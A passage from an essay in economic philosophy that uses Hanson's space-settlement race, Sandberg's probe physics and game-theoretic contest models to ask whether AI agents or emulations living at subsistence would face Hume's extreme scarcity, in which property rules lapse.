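The general argument works the same way. If G is greater than 1 at the front, some colony can launch a little earlier or send its seeds a little farther, lose more of them, and still leave at least one successor. Its descendants pull ahead and become the new front. This can continue until G equals 1, when any further gain in speed would make the lineage shrink. Hanson concludes that, on average, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis at the front colonises another oasis.

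This is a Malthusian condition because a colony at the front has just enough to replace itself. Hanson describes great growth at the oases, matched by great death between them. These settlers have enough stars, but they have nothing to spare because they spend everything on staying ahead. They lose 9,999 out of 10,000 seeds because shorter, safer flights would leave them behind.

Competition also affects what they spend resources on. In the example, a seed that failed at half the rate would need only 100 launches per survivor instead of 10,000, so a colony would spend up to 100 times as much on it. Anything that doesn't help a seed arrive or help the colony launch sooner is a luxury.

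### What the race leaves behind

In Hanson's model, settlers at the front of the race want resources that support fast growth, so they leave behind whatever takes too long to exploit. The race therefore destroys less than his title suggests. Hanson compares the front to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and passes over the slow-burning trunks.

Hanson was partly trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of anyone using the resources around other stars. One survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that surrounding material blocked less than 1% of each star's light. This would be surprising if settlers used everything, but a fast front of settlers might have passed through without collecting the starlight because that would have taken too long. Hanson never estimates what share of all resources the race would burn, and his equations are compatible with a very small one.

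The model also gives little detail about who would live in the regions behind the front. Settlers who fall behind but still want to catch up would leave an oasis as soon as its growth slowed. But Hanson admits that he has not properly considered slower waves of settlers with other values, who might use what the first wave ignored. If a second wave from the same origin moved at 79% of the speed of the first, it would eventually occupy about half the volume the first had reached, since 0.79³ is 0.49. Hanson also leaves out agreements and property rights among the colonies.

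*Against the Empire* (2008) describes a bleaker outcome, in which expansionist civilisations create a front of industrial activity around a "largely exhausted volume of space". It argues that an arms race would make them use resources less efficiently, and that settlement would take far more resources where they had to conquer occupied sites. This would be more wasteful than Hanson's fire, but it would happen only if resources that are slow to extract were worth extracting and wars of conquest were worth fighting. Hanson doubts both for settlers in a hurry.

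### The frontier in a million years

Ten years after the first paper, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* described life near the edge of such a wave a million years from now. He expected colonists there to live at subsistence and spend little on luxuries, though they might still find happiness and value in their lives. He estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants.

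Settlers who fell behind would get worse oases and face a greater risk of finding them occupied. They would also become more willing to gamble. A settler who couldn't realistically catch up at a moderate speed might accept a large risk of going slower for a small chance of going much faster.

Hanson is more hopeful about regions far behind the front. He thinks a lineage could stay competitive for a long time while occasionally leaving a few colonists behind to develop an oasis. These colonists could resettle the abandoned oases nearby, turning the region from "dead and empty" to "lively and full". Competition at the front selects only weakly against leaving colonists behind, so he thinks the colonists' way of life might depend on fairly arbitrary features of the settlers who first came through.

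So even if Hanson is right about the front, it doesn't follow that incomes fall to subsistence everywhere (step 4 of the argument about AI agents). The colonists behind the front could still copy themselves into poverty, but for the same reasons as agents in one crowded solar system. They might avoid this if each oasis had a single authority that limited copying.

Hanson thinks settlers could prevent the race only if they coordinated early. While the region near Earth is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped fleets to overtake anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth there slows, those who leave can stay ahead. His 1998 model suggests that settlers who wanted to stay competitive wouldn't leave in earnest until growth at home had begun to slow, which is also when control from home would begin to weaken.

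### Can patient settlers keep up?

A civilisation that cares about good lives need not fall behind one that cares only about speed. It can race just as hard at first, then use its resources for other purposes once there is nothing left to win. Its seeds need to carry instructions for what to do later, but they already carry a lot of information for navigation and manufacturing. If the extra instructions slowed a seed by one part in a trillion, it would be less than four light-days behind after ten billion light-years. Luck would have a much larger effect, because a single collision with dust could destroy the seed.

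In an infinite universe, even this tiny handicap would eventually matter. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from us, and settlers can never reach those beyond a certain distance, so selection can act only over a limited distance. Settlers approaching the last reachable galaxies also have less reason to use resources to travel faster, because fewer places are left to claim.

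This reply requires the seeds to keep their original goals over billions of years. Reliable copying and error correction might make that possible, but the goals must also specify when to stop racing. Otherwise, a lineage may keep racing to one more oasis and never begin the good lives it was racing to create. The reply also requires the civilisation to prepare its seeds before the race begins, since it couldn't easily change their instructions after they left.

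### Longer flights and fewer generations

Hanson's selection effect needs many generations of colonies. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that settlers might need only two or three. They would first take Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. They calculate that this would take about 31 years, because each new collector provides energy for making more. The swarm would then power the launch of probes directly to every reachable galaxy, each carrying a 30-gram self-replicating machine.

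| Engine for slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies in reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The antimatter probes need less energy than the fusion probes because each weighs 5 kilograms instead of 15 tonnes. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, collecting the energy would take roughly 900 to 11,000 years, which is still very short compared with a flight to another galaxy.

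On arrival, the machine would build another swarm of collectors and send probes to nearly every star in its galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg say that Hanson's model assumes short jumps between colonies, which give the settlers many chances to drift towards speed above all else. With two or three generations there are far fewer chances to drift, so a single group could keep its original aims throughout the expansion and would have no tendency to waste resources.

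The number of flights also limits how much a race can burn. Suppose settlers eventually fill a sphere, and every colony burns everything it has to launch the next generation, except the last colonies, which have nowhere left to go. If the settlers cross the radius in 100 equal flights, launch sites fill the sphere out to 99% of its radius, which is 0.99³, or 97%, of its volume. If they cross it in two, launch sites fill the sphere out to only half its radius, which is 12.5% of its volume. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the share burned is far smaller, because one star can launch probes to all the others in its galaxy.

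Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their probe design. They estimate that at 99% of the speed of light, about 31 probes must leave for one to survive the trip to the most distant galaxies. This number grows exponentially with the density of the dust. If dangerous particles were ten times as common, settlers would have to send about 700 trillion probes to each of those galaxies, and shorter flights would look much better.

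Even a few stops to gather resources can help a group reach a distant star first. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, imagines two groups heading for a star 200 light-years away. The first uses 80% of a solar system's resources to go straight there at 83% of the speed of light, and arrives after 240 years. The second can manage only 55% at first, but it gathers resources from nearby stars on the way and arrives after 214 years. It would lose if it spent less than seven years gathering, or more than forty. Hanson's settlers are therefore right to stop sometimes, but one useful stop doesn't produce hundreds of generations of selection.

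Having few generations also doesn't stop civilisations that start in different places from competing. In the model in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), fast-expanding civilisations tend to dominate the universe even if they appear much less often than slower ones. A civilisation could keep its values perfectly and still lose most of the territory to a faster one.

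### How much fuel can a race use?

The case for expecting great waste comes from the physics of fast travel. The energy needed to accelerate a probe grows without limit as it approaches the speed of light, so a group can always spend more to go slightly faster. Sandberg shows that if a group makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy for launching them, their speed is

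v = c × √(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. The last column of this table follows from the formula, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

| Share of mass burned | Speed, as a share of light speed | Arrival after light, over a million light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 155,000 years |
| 90% | 99.5% | 5,000 years |
| 99% | 99.995% | 50 years |
| 99.9% | 99.99995% | 6 months |

A traveller who only wants to arrive has little reason to burn 99% of its mass instead of 90%, because doing so saves about 5,000 years out of a million and leaves a tenth as much mass for probes. But if whoever arrives first gets the whole galaxy, a group that burns 90% loses it to one that burns 99%, which loses it to one that burns 99.9%. Each group therefore has a reason to burn almost everything it holds, even though they could have divided the same galaxies at lower speeds.

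Practical limits would probably stop this contest before it used up everything. A fast probe needs fuel to slow down at its destination. Sandberg finds that even with a perfect engine, a probe travelling at 99.5% of the speed of light must weigh nearly 20 times as much as its payload. Gas between the stars also heats the probe, and at about 99.7% of the speed of light, a one-metre cube would reach the melting temperature of iron. A long, thin probe could go faster, but once a group's probes reach the highest speed they can survive, more fuel doesn't help.

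The settlers can also gather their fuel from a much smaller region than the one they hope to win. The energy a given mass can provide doesn't depend on how far the probes will fly, and the mass in a region grows with the cube of its radius. Sandberg considers an extreme speed at which each probe carries about a hundred million times its own mass in energy. Reaching it would take about a hundred million times as much material as reaching 87% of the speed of light, but the settlers would have to gather it from a radius only 464 times as large. He thinks one solar system could supply enough for the lower speed. The extreme speed would then take the resources of about a hundred million solar systems, a tiny share of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe.

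Sandberg concludes that settling space on a large scale need not waste significant resources, with two exceptions. One is a journey so dangerous that settlers must send enormous numbers of probes. The other is a race in which everyone has reached the speed limit, so each extra probe adds another chance of winning.

In a standard economic model of this second kind of contest, each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. With n equal groups and a prize worth V, each group does best to spend V × (n − 1) ÷ n². Two groups together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90% of it. With very many groups, spending approaches the full value, much as open access used up the whole surplus in the earlier example of an unowned site. But the groups can't spend more than they already hold. If each prize is a thousand times larger than everything they have won so far,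 they may spend all their savings on the contest and still lose only about a thousandth of the total.

The disagreement about waste therefore depends mostly on how far a probe can fly without stopping. The waste Hanson describes is more likely if flights are short, the speed limit is high and whole stars can be converted into energy quickly. Long flights through fairly clean space would leave most resources intact unless the winners later fought over them. Nobody knows how much dangerous dust lies between the galaxies or how fast a civilisation could use up a star, but Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations make it hard to treat near-total waste as the default.

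Waste and poverty can also each occur without the other. A group that wins a galaxy with little waste may fill it with copies until each has just enough to run, while the few survivors of an extremely wasteful race might be rich for a long time.

### A race without property

Hume's famine suspends rules that used to work. In Hanson's race to settle space, there has never been a working rule about who owns unreached stars, because no one can enforce one, so scarcity has no rule to suspend. There may be plenty of stars ahead, but a settler who leaves one alone only lets the next settler take it. The settler's position is closer to that of Hume's decent man among ruffians, although the other settlers need not be greedy or short-sighted, since distance alone would prevent them from relying on one another.

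In Hanson's model, the first settlers to reach an oasis keep it because taking it from them would not be worth the effort. Sandberg adds that an occupant could threaten to destroy the resources before an invader got them. If attacking took little effort, neither account would give the occupant a right that the attacker respected. In Hume's terms, the occupant has possession but not property, because no convention protects it.

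Such a convention might still appear among neighbours. Hanson suggests that intense competition could favour groups of colonists who travel along the same path, keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Although members would be as poor as everyone else at the front, respecting one another's targets would help them stay there. This is speculation, but it counts against the idea that poverty alone makes property rules useless.

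Most AI agents on or near Earth could keep such rules more easily than Hanson's settlers could. Two agents in the same data centre can exchange messages in a fraction of a second, and an operator who notices one taking the other's computing time can cut off its power long before it builds any defences.

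## Is life at subsistence the extreme scarcity Hume described?

Step 6 of the argument is false if taken literally. In Hume's extreme scarcity, most members of a society must die however hard they work, but an agent at subsistence earns exactly what it costs to run, so it keeps running. A population could stay at subsistence for centuries. According to Hanson, most humans before industry roughly did, and many of them lived under laws against theft.

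Hume was also describing an emergency. He imagines a society that has fallen into want and calls its condition a "pressing emergence". Subsistence, by contrast, is where a growing population settles when nothing has gone wrong. Step 6 therefore requires something to push a population from subsistence into the emergency, and how large that disruption must be depends on who owns the resources.

### A slump at the site

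At the site in the worked example, L agents produce 2,000 × √L units a year, and each needs 1 unit a year to run, so they reach subsistence at 1 million agents if somebody owns the site and at 4 million under open access.

Now suppose that part of the power supply fails for good, and L agents can produce only 1,400 × √L.

| | Owned site | Open access |
|---|---|---|
| Agents before the slump | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
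| Output if they all keep working | 1,400,000 | 2,800,000 |
| Cost of running them all | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Income of each agent | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Agents left once income is back to 1 | 490,000 | 1,960,000 |

The two slumps look the same to the agents. In both, an agent's income falls by 30% and 51% of the population stops. But the damaged site could support up to 1.96 million agents, because that many would produce 1,400 × 1,400 = 1.96 million units, exactly what they need. That limit is almost twice the population of the owned site and less than half the population under open access.

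So on the owned site nobody has to stop. There is enough for everyone and 400,000 units to spare. More than half the agents stop anyway, because the owner won't pay 1 for an agent that adds only 0.7. The owner doesn't gain much from this. Keeping everyone would leave a rent of 400,000, and letting 510,000 agents stop leaves 490,000, so the owner gains less than 0.2 units a year for each agent that stops. (The economist Amartya Sen is known for a similar point about human famines, that people can starve beside food they can't afford.)

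Hume considered this kind of want. He grants that everyone would have the necessities of life if people shared nature's gifts equally and worked to improve them, and that a rich man's trivial luxury often "costs more than bread to many families". He still thinks property should stay in force. By his standard, then, the slump on the owned site doesn't suspend justice. The government might open the granaries, and agents about to stop might have a right of necessity against the owner's surplus, but neither would entitle the agents to take from one another.

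Under open access there is no surplus to share. The 2.8 million units can't keep 2.8 million agents running, because the agents that stop also stop producing. The remaining 2.8 million would make only about 2.34 million units, which would force more of them to stop, and so on down to 1.96 million. Most of the original four million can't keep running at full speed whatever they do, so this case meets Hume's condition if stopping counts as perishing.

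The slump only just meets Hume's condition. If it had cut the 2,000 to 1,420, the site could have supported slightly more than half of the agents. A lasting fall in productivity has to exceed about 29% under open access, or about 65% on the owned site, before most agents must stop. The difference comes from the rent, which protects the agents only while somebody can redirect it to them. If a million retired humans live on the rent, or the owner has already spent it on more copies, sharing it saves some by starving others.

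Hume's condition also requires everyone to be in extreme misery. Hanson denies that poor ems would be miserable. He expects them to have mentally challenging work, very good entertainment and a comfortable retirement, and says poverty hurts less when most people share it. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that this greatly overstates how well ems would live. If AI agents feel nothing, it is hard to say what misery would mean for them, and only the part of Hume's condition about perishing could be tested.

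### Can an agent perish?

A person who can't afford food for two months dies before the next harvest. When an AI agent can't pay for its hardware, its operator has several options.

| What the operator does | What the agent loses | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the only copy | Everything | 0 |
| Deletes one copy of many | Whatever that copy had learned by itself | 0 |
| Stores the agent | Its time, and probably its job | Close to 0 |
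| Runs it at a thousandth of its speed | All but about nine hours of each year | 0.001 |

The last figure depends on cost staying proportional to speed, which Hanson expects for ems down to at least a millionth of human speed.

Hanson thinks ems would not regard the end of one copy among many as death. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he calls the copies that end after a shift "spurs". He expects an em to see an ended spur as a part of itself that it chose not to remember. Ems could also afford to save a backup at least every five minutes of their own time, so a deleted copy need not lose much.

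The reviewer in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* was not convinced. Each spur would be a fully aware mind with its own identity, and the reviewer expected conflict over ending them. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks our usual ideas of death and personal continuity no longer straightforwardly apply to such minds, and that people would need to develop new concepts and customs for them.

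Counting every ended copy as a death would make Hume's condition of extreme scarcity far too easy to meet. Shulman and Bostrom note that an operator can delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with the newest edition, so economic pressure could lead to an enormous number of short lives relative to the number of minds alive at any moment. Nearly every agent might be replaced within a week while output kept rising. This might seriously wrong the agents, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that minds that die young when they could have lived long may have an especially strong claim to resources. But a society that replaces its members this quickly isn't short of anything, and its property rules are still useful.

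Slowing down, by contrast, makes the condition very hard to meet. In the open-access slump, all four million agents could keep running at 49% of their normal speed. Together they would do as much work as 1.96 million agents at full speed, at the same running cost, so output would just cover their costs. They might not need to agree on this, because an agent that loses 0.3 units a year at full speed can halve its loss by running half as fast. Hume asks what "the utmost frugality" could achieve, and starving humans cannot be frugal in this way.

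Agents that nobody needs could run far more slowly. Keeping 2.04 million of them at a thousandth of normal speed would cost 2,040 units a year, about a tenth of a percent of what the others produce. At that speed, a ten-year slump would be equivalent to less than four days for them. If savings earned 5% a year, an agent could pay for this indefinitely with 0.02 units, roughly the cost of running at full speed for a week. Today's AI agents are also easy to pause, since an operator needs to keep only one copy of the shared model, plus each agent's notes and memory.

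The low price of a slow retirement doesn't guarantee that anyone will offer it. In a 2008 reply to Shulman's *“Evicting” Brain Emulations*, Hanson suggested that lenders who rent bodies to ems might have to promise them a minimum standard of retirement, perhaps immortality in a cheap, slow virtual reality. But he thought societies that could avoid such promises and still have few revolts would have a substantial competitive advantage.

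Slow agents also need society to last. If it collapses after a century, an agent running at a thousandth of normal speed will have experienced about five weeks. An agent in storage needs somebody to restart it, and after a long slump an employer would probably prefer a newer model. An agent that is never restarted has perished in every way that matters to it.

An agent in storage can't defend its savings or the disk it is on, so it depends more than a running agent does on others respecting property. If a slump led the running agents to start taking what they needed, storage would no longer be safe, and agents that might have accepted it would have a reason to fight instead. A population with cheap storage could therefore still end up in Hume's emergency, through a failure of its rules rather than a shortage of power at the site.

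### Is the shortage the agents' own fault?

The four million agents could have avoided their emergency by making fewer copies. A million agents sharing the site under open access would still have had 1.4 units each in the slump. Hume's exception considers only what a society can do now, not how it came to be starving. At most, his condition requires the agents to stop copying during the slump, since a population that keeps adding members isn't being as frugal as it could be.

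The tradition behind the right of necessity is stricter. Pufendorf withheld the right from people whose own idleness had made them poor. An agent that spent all its savings on copies wasn't idle, but it could have stayed out of need and chose not to, so the same reasoning seems to apply.

Among these agents, however, being in need is very weak evidence of fault. The last copy to join the four million lowers each other agent's income by about one eight-millionth of its running cost, so no single agent's copying made much difference to anyone. Refusing to copy did not protect an agent either, because under open access an agent that never made a copy is exactly as poor as one that made a thousand. Anyone applying a rule that denied help to agents who caused their own need would have to examine each agent's history, and would find most of the cause of its need in the histories of the others.

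It is harder to say whether the copies themselves are to blame. Suppose an agent decides on Monday to copy itself, and on Tuesday two agents remember making that decision. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. If it is a new person, it is no more to blame for existing than a child is, but if it is the same person, it chose to copy itself and may be partly to blame.

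But if we blame a copy for the original's decision because they are the same person, it would be unfair to deny the copy a share of what the original owned. Hanson's contract lawyer keeps everything, and her copy starts with nothing. With a fair share of the original's assets, the copy might not be in need.

Hanson argues that copies have nothing to complain about. In the comments on his 2008 reply, he wrote that possible people, if they could take part in the bargain, would prefer a chance at a short life to no life. Shulman answered that people who don't exist yet can't be parties to a bargain. Even if Hanson is right, his argument shows only that making a copy doesn't wrong it. A man can be glad that his poor parents had him and still take someone else's bread when he is starving. The copy would have to agree to something more specific to give up that option, such as ending quietly when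 its money ran out.

So in most cases the copy seems to be innocent, and whoever made it should pay for its support. For today's AI agents that would be a company. If the maker can't pay, the copy's claim falls on others. This creates a bad incentive, because an agent could make a thousand copies it couldn't support and let each take what it needed from the neighbours. As with a basic income, fast copying could make the claims "effectively insatiable", in Shulman and Bostrom's words.

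One way to limit these claims is to count only what a copy needs to survive. If running slowly is enough, its neighbours owe it 0.001 units a year instead of 1. The neighbours could also charge the debt to the copy's maker, extending Grotius's rule that a person who takes from necessity must repay when he can. But a maker with no assets can't repay anything, and one that wanted to exploit its neighbours could offset the lower payment by making a thousand times as many copies.

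### Living without reserves

Step 6 is more convincing as a claim about risk. An agent at subsistence cannot save, so even a brief loss of income can stop it. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance every month of finding no work. With no savings and no credit, only 54% would last a year, and most would have stopped within 14 months. If each agent had a reserve of one month's running cost, and could refill it after a single good month, 97% would last the year. On this view, most agents at subsistence can expect to perish before long, even though they are not perishing yet.

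Shulman imagined ems in this position: millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, working in one of Google's server farms when a new programming language reduces the demand for their skills. Copies of another programmer, Bob, know the new language and offer to do the work more cheaply. The Alices can't spare thousands of hours to retrain. Teaching each Alice separately would be wasteful anyway, so lenders pay to train one em and then copy it. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them from their hardware. Shulman expected this to happen repeatedly, so that the overwhelming majority of ems would live at subsistence while reasonably expecting to fall below it and die, and he doubted that they would accept this peacefully.

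Hanson replied that many poor societies had accepted the starvation of the poor and the killing of old people who could no longer work. But people accept others' deaths more easily than their own, and the Alices' situation is worse than that of a single spur. Because they have the same skills, they lose their work together, so no copies remain to carry on. To avoid this, Hanson suggested training the copies of an em in several different ways so that the whole group wouldn't become obsolete at once.

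The Alices might also care more about the group than about themselves. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that selection would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. These emulations might accept the loss of many copies without the desperation that Hume expected in a starving city. But they might fight harder if the whole group was about to end.

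The Alices have good reason to be afraid, but they aren't in the kind of famine Hume described. The Bobs replaced them by doing the same work at lower cost, so society has more to share than before and could easily keep the Alices running slowly. They are like the agents who stopped on the owned site beside 400,000 spare units. Shulman's example is good evidence that agents near subsistence might steal or fight, but much weaker evidence that they would do nothing wrong by taking from agents as poor as themselves.

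Agents can also insure one another against bad luck that strikes them at different times. As long as average income covers the running cost, those with work can support those without it, and nobody has to stop. If members keep their contracts when it is their turn to pay, the pool fails only when most of them lose income together, as in the slump. Because the insurance depends on those contracts, this kind of poverty makes rules of justice more useful.

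Only a narrower version of step 6 remains. A population at subsistence can fall into extreme scarcity if a large shock hits everyone at once, but only if the agents have no rent to draw on, no savings and no way to slow down. In the open-access slump, the agents fall short by 1.2 million units in the first year, or 0.3 each. Savings worth less than four months' running cost would therefore get all of them through a year-long slump.

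It is uncertain whether agents near subsistence would have such savings. Hanson's estimate of em wages allows a margin above running cost, and an agent that earned 1.43 times its running cost could survive a 30% fall in wages without using its savings. Competition might eliminate this margin. A family of agents that spends everything on copies grows faster in good years but loses half its members in each slump, while a family that saves loses none. The spenders will still outnumber the savers if their extra growth between slumps more than doubles their numbers relative to the savers', and copying is fast enough that this might not take long. Savings are also most valuable to thieves during a slump, so agents have less reason to save if they can't trust their neighbours not to steal.

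## When does respecting property pay an agent close to the survival threshold?

An agent can rely on its savings in a slump only if its neighbours don't take them. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when an agent that is running out of resources no longer benefits from following Hume's convention of property.

### Property as a convention

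Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, restates the account in the *Treatise* in these terms. A rule such as leaving other people's goods alone is a convention in Hume's sense if everyone knows that:

- everyone keeps the rule;
- everyone expects the others to keep it;
- each person prefers to keep it as long as the others do;
- everyone is better off than they would be with no rule at all.

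A person can be better off with a property rule than without it and still be tempted to steal while everyone else obeys it. In the *Treatise*, Hume claimed that such thefts are against the thief's long-term interest because they undermine the practice of respecting property. Sugden finds this claim surprising for a large society. He thinks Hume may have had second thoughts, since the *Enquiry* doesn't contradict a "sensible knave" who expects one injustice to make him richer without doing society much harm.

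Theft can feel wrong even when it benefits the thief. According to Sugden, people resent someone who deliberately harms them by breaking a rule they had good reason to expect him to keep, and other people who keep the rule sympathise. So a lone starving thief in an orderly city would still face resentment. But if most people are stealing, nobody has good reason to expect anything else, and this source of obligation disappears. That partly supports Hume's focus on the greater number, although the obligation depends on how many people steal rather than how many are dying.

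### The chance of meeting again

Suppose two agents each have a store of computing credit that the other could raid. If neither raids, each gets 3. If only one raids, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both raid, each gets 1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because in a single meeting each agent does better by raiding whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both raid than if neither does. But Taylor, in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, thought that single meetings had little to do with anything important in the real world, and he studied games that people play an indefinite number of times.

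Let t be the gain from taking, r the payoff from mutual respect, p the payoff from conflict, and w the chance that the agents will meet again after each meeting. Each agent respects the other's store until the other raids, and raids at every meeting after that. An agent that always respects property can expect

r + wr + w²r + … = r ÷ (1 − w)

and an agent that raids now can expect

t + wp ÷ (1 − w).

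Multiplying both by 1 − w shows that respect pays if r ≥ t − w(t − p), or

w ≥ (t − r) ÷ (t − p).

Suppose an agent gets 5 for raiding another that doesn't raid back, 3 if both respect property and 1 if both raid. Respect can then last only if the agents' chance of meeting again is at least (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1), or 50%. Even then, both may raid, because an agent that expects the other to raid gets 1 by raiding and 0 by respecting property.

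Poverty can make this condition fail by making it less likely that both agents will still be running. If each has a 70% chance of lasting until the next meeting, and their risks are independent, the chance w that they meet again is only 49%. Poverty can also change the payoffs. If a slump cut the payoff from mutual respect from 3 to 2, the agents would need a 75% chance of meeting again to satisfy the condition.

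The risk that matters is that one agent will stop before the two meet again, and AI agents may deal with each other very often. If two agents each have a 5% chance of stopping every month but meet every hour, the chance that they will meet again is over 99.9%. They could be very poor and still have good reason to respect each other's property, as long as neither can take everything at once.

### An agent with little to lose

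In the repeated game, a gain of 5 is assumed to be worth the same to every agent. This assumption fails near the survival threshold, the level of resources below which an agent stops operating.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of surviving the month if it respects its neighbours' property and a 60% chance if it takes some. If it survives, its future is worth 10 to it. The expected value of respecting property is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the expected value of taking is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent gains 5 by taking, so only an expected penalty of at least 5 can deter it. A fine won't deter it, because it owns nothing to forfeit.

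A more valuable future gives an agent close to the survival threshold more reason to steal. In the repeated game, an agent respects property to protect its future dealings, but this agent needs to steal to survive and have any. If its future were worth 100, it would gain 50 by stealing.

Shutting a thief down after the theft might be the heaviest penalty its neighbours could impose. If they catch a fraction q of thieves, a desperate agent that steals survives with probability 0.6 × (1 − q). This falls to 10%, its chance if it stays honest, only if they catch five thieves out of six. For a more comfortable agent, with a 90% chance of surviving honestly and a 95% chance if it steals and isn't caught, catching about one thief in nineteen would remove the advantage of stealing. Neighbours could also give the desperate agent enough to raise its honest chance from 10% to 50%, which would reduce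 what it gains by stealing from 50 percentage points to 10.

If the victim is as poor as the thief, the theft only moves a chance of survival from one agent to the other, as it would between lifeboat passengers with one ration each.

### Animals without prospects

Biologists faced a similar problem in explaining why intruders usually give way to an animal that already holds a territory. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) looked for an "evolutionarily stable strategy", one that no rare alternative can beat once the whole population follows it. They found that fighting for one's own territory and retreating from another's is stable if the value of winning a fight, V, is less than the cost of losing it, C.

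Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, accepts the algebra but points out that V and C depend on what the rest of the population does. If others respect ownership, a winner keeps the territory for a long time, so V is high. An intruder that retreats may never find a territory, so it loses little if it dies fighting, and C is low. So when others respect ownership, some animals without a territory have no reason to do the same. Grafen calls this the "desperado effect".

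Suppose, for illustration, that a territory is worth ten offspring, the loser of a fight dies, and an intruder has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth five offspring to the intruder. Retreating is worth ten times its chance of finding a vacant territory later, so it should retreat if that chance is above one half and fight if it is below. If the chance is only 5%, retreating is worth 0.5 offspring, so compared with retreating, the intruder loses 0.5 by dying (C) and gains 9.5 by winning (V). Even an intruder with one chance in ten of winning should then fight, because fighting is worth one offspring.

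Grafen's argument depends on three conditions: territories last for some time, animals can't reproduce without one, and vacancies are rare. Speckled wood butterflies, which occupy patches of sunlight on the forest floor, meet none of them well. A patch may be gone in two hours and new ones keep appearing, so an intruder loses little by leaving. Chips in a Malthusian economy fit the conditions much better, because they last for years, an agent can't run without them, and other agents already occupy nearly all of them.

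Like ownership, a rule that the larger animal always wins can create desperados, because the smallest adult will lose for the rest of its life and has no reason to give way. Letting the younger animal win has the same problem, since an old animal has nothing to wait for. Letting the older animal win avoids it, because a young animal that gives way can expect its turn later. So a rule that has agents take turns on scarce hardware, as the fishers of Alanya take turns on the best spots, may hold where permanent ownership fails, provided agents can survive until their turn comes.

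Animals' behaviour doesn't settle whether Grafen is right. He thinks an intruder may visit many territories, leave quickly when an owner appears, and save its one serious fight for the weakest owner. An observer would see many intruders give way, which looks like respect for ownership. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) reviewed the studies of animal contests and found the results inconclusive, partly because experiments often can't separate an animal's motivation to fight from the outcome.

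### Living by fighting

Grafen's desperados attack owners in a population that otherwise respects ownership. In *Anarchy and its breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer examines what happens when nobody respects it, with examples ranging from gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago to elephant seals fighting over females. He calls these situations anarchy, which he distinguishes from chaos because contenders who hold only what they can defend may still reach a stable balance. He also distinguishes anarchy from "amorphy", in which nobody tries to hold anything, as when fish in the open sea eat whatever they come across.

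In Hirshleifer's model, contenders divide their resources between production and fighting. If two of them put F₁ and F₂ into fighting, they win shares of the total in the ratio

p₁ ÷ p₂ = (F₁ ÷ F₂)ᵐ

where m is the decisiveness of fighting, or how much a small advantage matters. The shares they win also pay for their next fight. Suppose both always spend the same fraction on fighting. If m is one half, a lead of 4 to 1 shrinks to 2 to 1 and then to 1.4 to 1. If m is 2, a lead of 1.1 to 1 becomes 21 to 1 after five fights, and the balance collapses as one contender takes nearly everything.

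Anarchy also breaks down if it leaves contenders with less income than they need to survive. This is more likely when there are more contenders, because each gets a smaller share and spends more of it on fighting. The table assumes that m is one half, total resources are 300, and each contender chooses the level of fighting that maximises its own long-run income.

| Contenders | Share spent on fighting | Income of each | Income of each if nobody fought |
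|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 100 | 150 |
| 4 | 43% | 43 | 75 |
| 8 | 47% | 20 | 37.5 |
| 15 | 48% | 10 | 20 |

If each agent needs an income of 20, anarchy can support eight contenders and peace can support fifteen. Copying under secure property could bring the population to fifteen agents at subsistence. If the others then stopped respecting property, no agent could live on its income. The population would have to fall by seven before the remaining eight could survive by fighting.

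The fifteen agents as a group have enough until they fight, so fighting causes their shortage. Hirshleifer described the opposite order, in which Malthusian pressure on incomes eventually leaves people to choose between fighting and starving. But one agent can't restore the peace by itself, because in this contest an agent that devotes nothing to fighting gets nothing if anyone else fights.

The result may also depend on whether each contender acts as a single decision-maker, as Hirshleifer assumes. In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hausken (2006) considers groups whose members face a collective action problem, in which each would rather leave the group's work to the others. He finds that a balance of fighting and production can then last even if fighting is highly decisive and members have strict income requirements, though the balance gradually becomes less stable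 as fighting becomes more decisive.

### How desperate agents can spoil trust

It may take only a few desperate agents to stop the rest from cooperating. De Courson and Nettle (2021), in *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, built a model of human crime in which agents choose among three actions at each step:

| Action | Change in resources |
|---|---|
| Work alone | None |
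| Cooperate in a group of five | Gain 0.2, or lose 1 if someone exploits the group |
| Exploit a cooperating group | Gain 5 with probability 2/3, or lose 10 with probability 1/3 |

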